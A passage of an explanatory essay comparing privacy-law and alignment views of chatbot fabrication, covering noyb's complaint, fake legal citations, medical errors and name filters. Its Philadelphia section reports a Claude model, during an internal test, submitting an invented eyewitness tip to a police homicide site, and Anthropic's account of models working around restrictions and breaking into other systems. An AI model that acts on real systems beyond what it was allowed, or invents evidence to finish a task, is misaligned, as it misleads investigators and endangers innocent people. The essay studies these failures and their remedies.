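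Both sides can more easily support a new duty if it exposes the company rather than its users. A safety plan, a whistleblower's warning and an outside test of a model all reveal something about the developer without identifying anyone who uses its chatbot. Digital rights groups have fought hardest against measures that expose users instead, such as age checks, identity checks on customers of computing services and scans for violent conversations.

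By that standard, fabrication is a promising subject for cooperation. A rule could require a company to publish how often its chatbot invents accusations about private individuals, measured with test questions instead of real conversations. noyb could cite the figure in a complaint, and an alignment researcher could use it to compare training methods. A duty to report individual incidents would be more difficult, because the evidence would come from users' private conversations.

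## What each account misses about confident fabrication

A published rate of invented accusations would leave out much of what chatbots make up. ChatGPT didn't accuse Max Schrems of anything when it got his birthday wrong. An invented court case mostly hurts people whom the citation doesn't name, and a false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 identified no suspect. The table applies the four questions to these three cases. The answers about the birthday come from noyb's complaint and from research by Kalai and colleagues, and the other answers extend the same reasoning.

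| Case | Account | Who is harmed? | What went wrong? | Who answers for it? | What fixes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong birthday | Digital rights | Schrems | False data about him | OpenAI, as controller | Correction or erasure, access to his data, a fine |
| | Alignment | Anyone who relies on the model | Training that rewards guesses | OpenAI, as developer | A model that abstains |
| Invented court citation | Digital rights | Often nobody with a privacy or defamation claim | Often no breach of either law | Usually the lawyer who filed it | Court sanctions |
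| | Alignment | Lawyers, clients and courts | A plausible reference with no case behind it | The developer | Abstention, or a search that checks the case exists |
| False police tip | Digital rights | Police, the victim's family, anyone wrongly suspected | False evidence in an official system | Anthropic | Prompt notice and removal |
| | Alignment | Anyone affected by the model's actions | A model that finished a task when it should have stopped | Anthropic | New training, monitoring, limits on access |

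### One birthday, described twice

OpenAI's researchers and noyb's lawyers happened to choose almost the same example. In their 2025 paper, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. noyb had complained about the same behaviour in ChatGPT a year earlier.

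A lawyer calls a chatbot's wrong date inaccurate personal data, and a statistician calls it an error. Both are describing the same kind of event, in which the true date was missing from the training data, the model had no way to work it out, and it guessed.

If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Schrems's correct birthday, the model would still guess the birthdays it hadn't learned. Even if all 460 of noyb's pending complaints were about birthdays and noyb won every one, ChatGPT could still get other people's birthdays wrong.

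Suppose better training cut the share of false answers about private individuals from 5% to 1%. Out of 100,000 such answers, 4,000 fewer would be false, a far bigger gain than any complaint could bring. But 1,000 would still be false, and the better average would not help the people they described. OpenAI's defence, as noyb quotes it, was that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research", which is true but of no use to Schrems.

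noyb can fairly reply that it never asked only for a corrected date. It called the problem structural and cited a newspaper's estimate that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. A regulator that granted its request for a wider investigation could order changes to the whole system. The single birthday was a way to get a regulator to look.

### Fabrications that name nobody

noyb's announcement of the complaint also suggested that made-up information "may be tolerable" when a student uses ChatGPT for homework, but not when it is about an individual. As an account of data protection law, this is correct. As a guide to harm it works badly, since the student might be a trainee nurse looking up a dose.

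Lawyers have produced the best public record of fabrications outside privacy law. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a fake citation. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported that it held 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025. Vaquill, a software vendor that analysed the entries, counted 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

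The total is about 17 times what it was 17 months earlier, but chatbots have not necessarily got worse. More people use them for legal work, and judges and opponents now look for fake cases. Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database isn't meant to cover every fake citation and generally leaves out allegations that no court accepted. It is therefore a minimum count of the filings that went wrong, and it doesn't show how many people used a chatbot and filed something accurate.

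A fabricated case in a court filing usually harms the client whose argument collapses, the opponent who pays a lawyer to search for the case, and anyone else waiting for the same judge. The accuracy principle helps none of them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, ChatGPT had invented whole opinions and attributed them to real judges. Under European law, those judges might have had a claim over the false attribution, but that was among the least important problems with the filing.

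Courts have mostly answered the third question by blaming the user. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a recent change to one state's court rules that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Holding the user responsible is reasonable for lawyers, who could lose their licence and can look up a case in minutes. It is much harsher on a tenant who represents herself and can't afford a legal database. Paying for one wouldn't guarantee accurate answers either. The library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers.

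Medical fabrications can do more damage. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease. On average, the models repeated or elaborated on the invention in 66% of cases. A prompt telling them to use only validated information reduced the average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Those models are now old, and the test was designed to mislead them. But a worried person who misremembers the name of a test could mislead a chatbot in the same way by accident. Nobody has a right to rectification when a chatbot fluently explains a disease that doesn't exist.

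Other laws can fill part of this gap. The EU's new product liability rules, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective chatbot could seek compensation without proving negligence. The rules cover injury and property damage, so they would probably help someone harmed by a wrong dose but not someone who only lost money because of a fake citation.

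No complaint of these kinds would remove the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame, which is that benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know." The people who write those benchmarks hold no data about Schrems and have sold nothing to a patient, so these complaints can't be brought against them. A large enough fine might lead a developer to ignore a benchmark's leaderboard, but the leaderboard would still reward its competitors for guessing.

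### What a lower error rate leaves out

Alignment researchers can address that incentive, but they usually measure only the total number of errors, which doesn't show whom the errors are about. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts the most fabrication about people who rarely appear in the training data, such as Ines Halloran. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors should be about people like her, who also have the least chance of publishing a correction that anyone will read.

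Benchmarks don't record this because they score how well an answer serves the person who asked. Halloran didn't ask, so she can't check the answer or decline to rely on it, and she will probably never see it. The proposed penalty for a wrong answer could in principle include her losses, but someone would have to estimate them, and the method doesn't require developers to consult her.

Scoring also makes silence look harmless, since a chatbot that refused to discuss Halloran at all could score better than one that sometimes got her wrong. Users saw something similar in late 2024, when ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Another was Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's Garante.

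A filter on a name hides true statements along with false ones, and it affects everybody who shares the name. "David Mayer" was on the list too, until OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Someone could also have tried to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name in it. A dentist might lose as many patients by disappearing from the software people use to find dentists as from the false accusation.

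Alignment researchers have a good answer to part of this. They didn't ask for name filters, which companies use when they face a legal threat and can't repair the model. Their preferred model would still give Halloran's address and decline only to make the claim about her licence. They can also argue that a right does little for people who don't know they need it, whereas better training would protect Halloran without any effort from her. This is probably the strongest argument for starting with the model, but it leaves open what a company owes the people whom better training fails to protect.

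### A false tip in Philadelphia

Chatbots increasingly act as agents that use websites and other software on someone's behalf, so a fabrication can go straight into an official file. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for help with unsolved murders.

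At 11:27 p.m., the model submitted a tip. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", placed this person near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms altogether.

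The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said the company had to stop its systems from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. In their statement, which also appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and working investigators.

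Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several incidents in which Claude took actions on real websites that the company had not intended. Anthropic judged that the incidents found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The company said it was changing its training. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools work.

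Anthropic considered what the tip had caused, which was almost nothing, and what it implied about Claude. The police saw it as false evidence in a murder inquiry, from a company they had no dealings with. If it had reached a detective, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or taken more interest in an innocent man who matched the description.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That doesn't explain the tip well, because no restriction blocked the model. It had a form to complete and no information to put in it, so it made up a witness. This looks more like the exam-style guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, with a blank form field in place of a question.

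A privacy lawyer would not have caught the false tip, because it named nobody, the police didn't know it was false or even that they had it, and the victim's family had no reason to ask. But privacy law does have a useful model for what should happen after a company finds such an error. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. With the same deadline, Anthropic would have called Philadelphia by 1 October, though it would still have taken ten weeks to notice the error.

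Alignment work did catch the tip, but late. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, concentrating at first on cybersecurity tests, and found most of the incidents this way. Factual benchmarks would not have caught the tip, because nobody had asked the model a question. Training the model to sound less certain would not have helped either, because the tip is already cautious. The writer "may have information" and wants to hear back only if it is relevant. The false part is the claim to have seen somebody. In the MASK benchmark's terms, that may be closer to a lie than the invented suspension was, because the same model, if asked neutrally, would presumably deny ever having been on a street in Philadelphia.

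As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report doesn't reveal how many incidents there were, how many transcripts the company read, or what proportion of test runs went wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether a false tip happens once in a thousand times or once in ten million. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the case, since the police would otherwise never have learned of it, but a city that depends on companies to disclose such incidents voluntarily is still in a weak position.

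### Whether people believe the answer

Neither the accuracy principle nor a benchmark takes into account whether anyone believes a false answer. Courts do in defamation cases, but they ask what a reasonable reader would believe, and experiments suggest that actual readers are worse at spotting errors than Judge Cason assumed in the Walters case.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people consistently overestimated how likely several models' answers to factual questions were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but were no more accurate. People's estimates improved noticeably when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer, using phrases that ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The models' probabilities therefore contained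 useful information about their reliability that their usual wording did not convey.

How a chatbot expresses doubt also affects whether readers act on its answers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with 404 participants and medical questions, "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept the chatbot's answers and made their own answers more accurate overall. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by another team led by Kim, tested 308 people and found that adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources, or visible contradictions in the explanation, reduced their reliance on wrong answers. That supports showing sources, but links could also reassure readers who never open them, as may have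 happened with Wolf River Electric's customers.

People can rely too much on chatbots, but they also ignore good answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Working alone, the three models in the study named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever it normally would, such as a search engine. Often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, but the person left it out of their answer. The models also made plain mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American telephone number and also Australia's emergency number.

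These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that may help less than it seems to if people also check answers less often. If a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch six, the other four cause harm. If a better chatbot gives five wrong answers in 100 and its users have stopped checking, all five cause harm. A developer who reported only the number of wrong answers would show errors falling by half while harm increased.

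### Combining the remedies

To publish a rate of false claims about private people, a company would first need a way to measure it. Testers could ask the chatbot about invented people, which would avoid compiling a file of facts about thousands of real ones, something privacy advocates would rightly oppose. If no dentist of a given name exists in a given town, anything the chatbot reports about her career is a fabrication. If it fabricated nothing in response to about 3,000 such questions, testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. This method would miss cases where a chatbot attaches one real person's record to another, so testers would also need some volunteers.

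The published figure should separate false accusations from harmless errors, count unnecessary refusals, and cover the product people use, including its web search. It would give alignment researchers a measure of errors about people other than the user, which most benchmarks don't offer.

A duty to abstain would go further. In its narrowest form, it would bar a chatbot from stating that a private person had committed a crime or professional misconduct unless the software had found a source that supports the claim. It is easy to check that the source exists but harder to check that it is about the right Ines Halloran, and the error rates of legal research tools show that a search alone won't guarantee it. An American court might also object to the state dictating what a chatbot says. The duty seems easier to justify for agents, where it would apply to an action. An agent could not submit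 a statement of fact to the police, a court or a licensing board until a person had confirmed it. That rule would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but it would also require an extra click from someone who had actually witnessed something and wanted help with the form.

Neither measure helps someone a chatbot has already described falsely, so people also need a way to complain. OpenAI's data removal form was meant to provide one, but The Decoder judged that it would limit the damage without solving the problem. In a better process, the company would first try to reproduce the error by asking about Halloran in several different ways, because a single failed attempt proves little when answers vary. It would then suppress the unsupported claim without blocking the chatbot's other statements about her. It would give her a reasoned answer within a month, the GDPR's normal limit for such requests,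 and add her case to the tests for its next model. That last step connects the two accounts, because one person's complaint would help the company find similar errors.

Politicians would try to use the channel to hide true stories. Requiring companies to keep any claim they can support with a reliable source would deal with many of those attempts, though a small company might still give in to a threatening letter. The channel also creates a privacy problem, because a company may have to keep a list of names and the false accusations against them to stop its chatbot from repeating those accusations. The HEW committee worried about just this sort of file in 1973. The list would need strict limits on access and reuse, and people would need to be able to find out whether they were on it.
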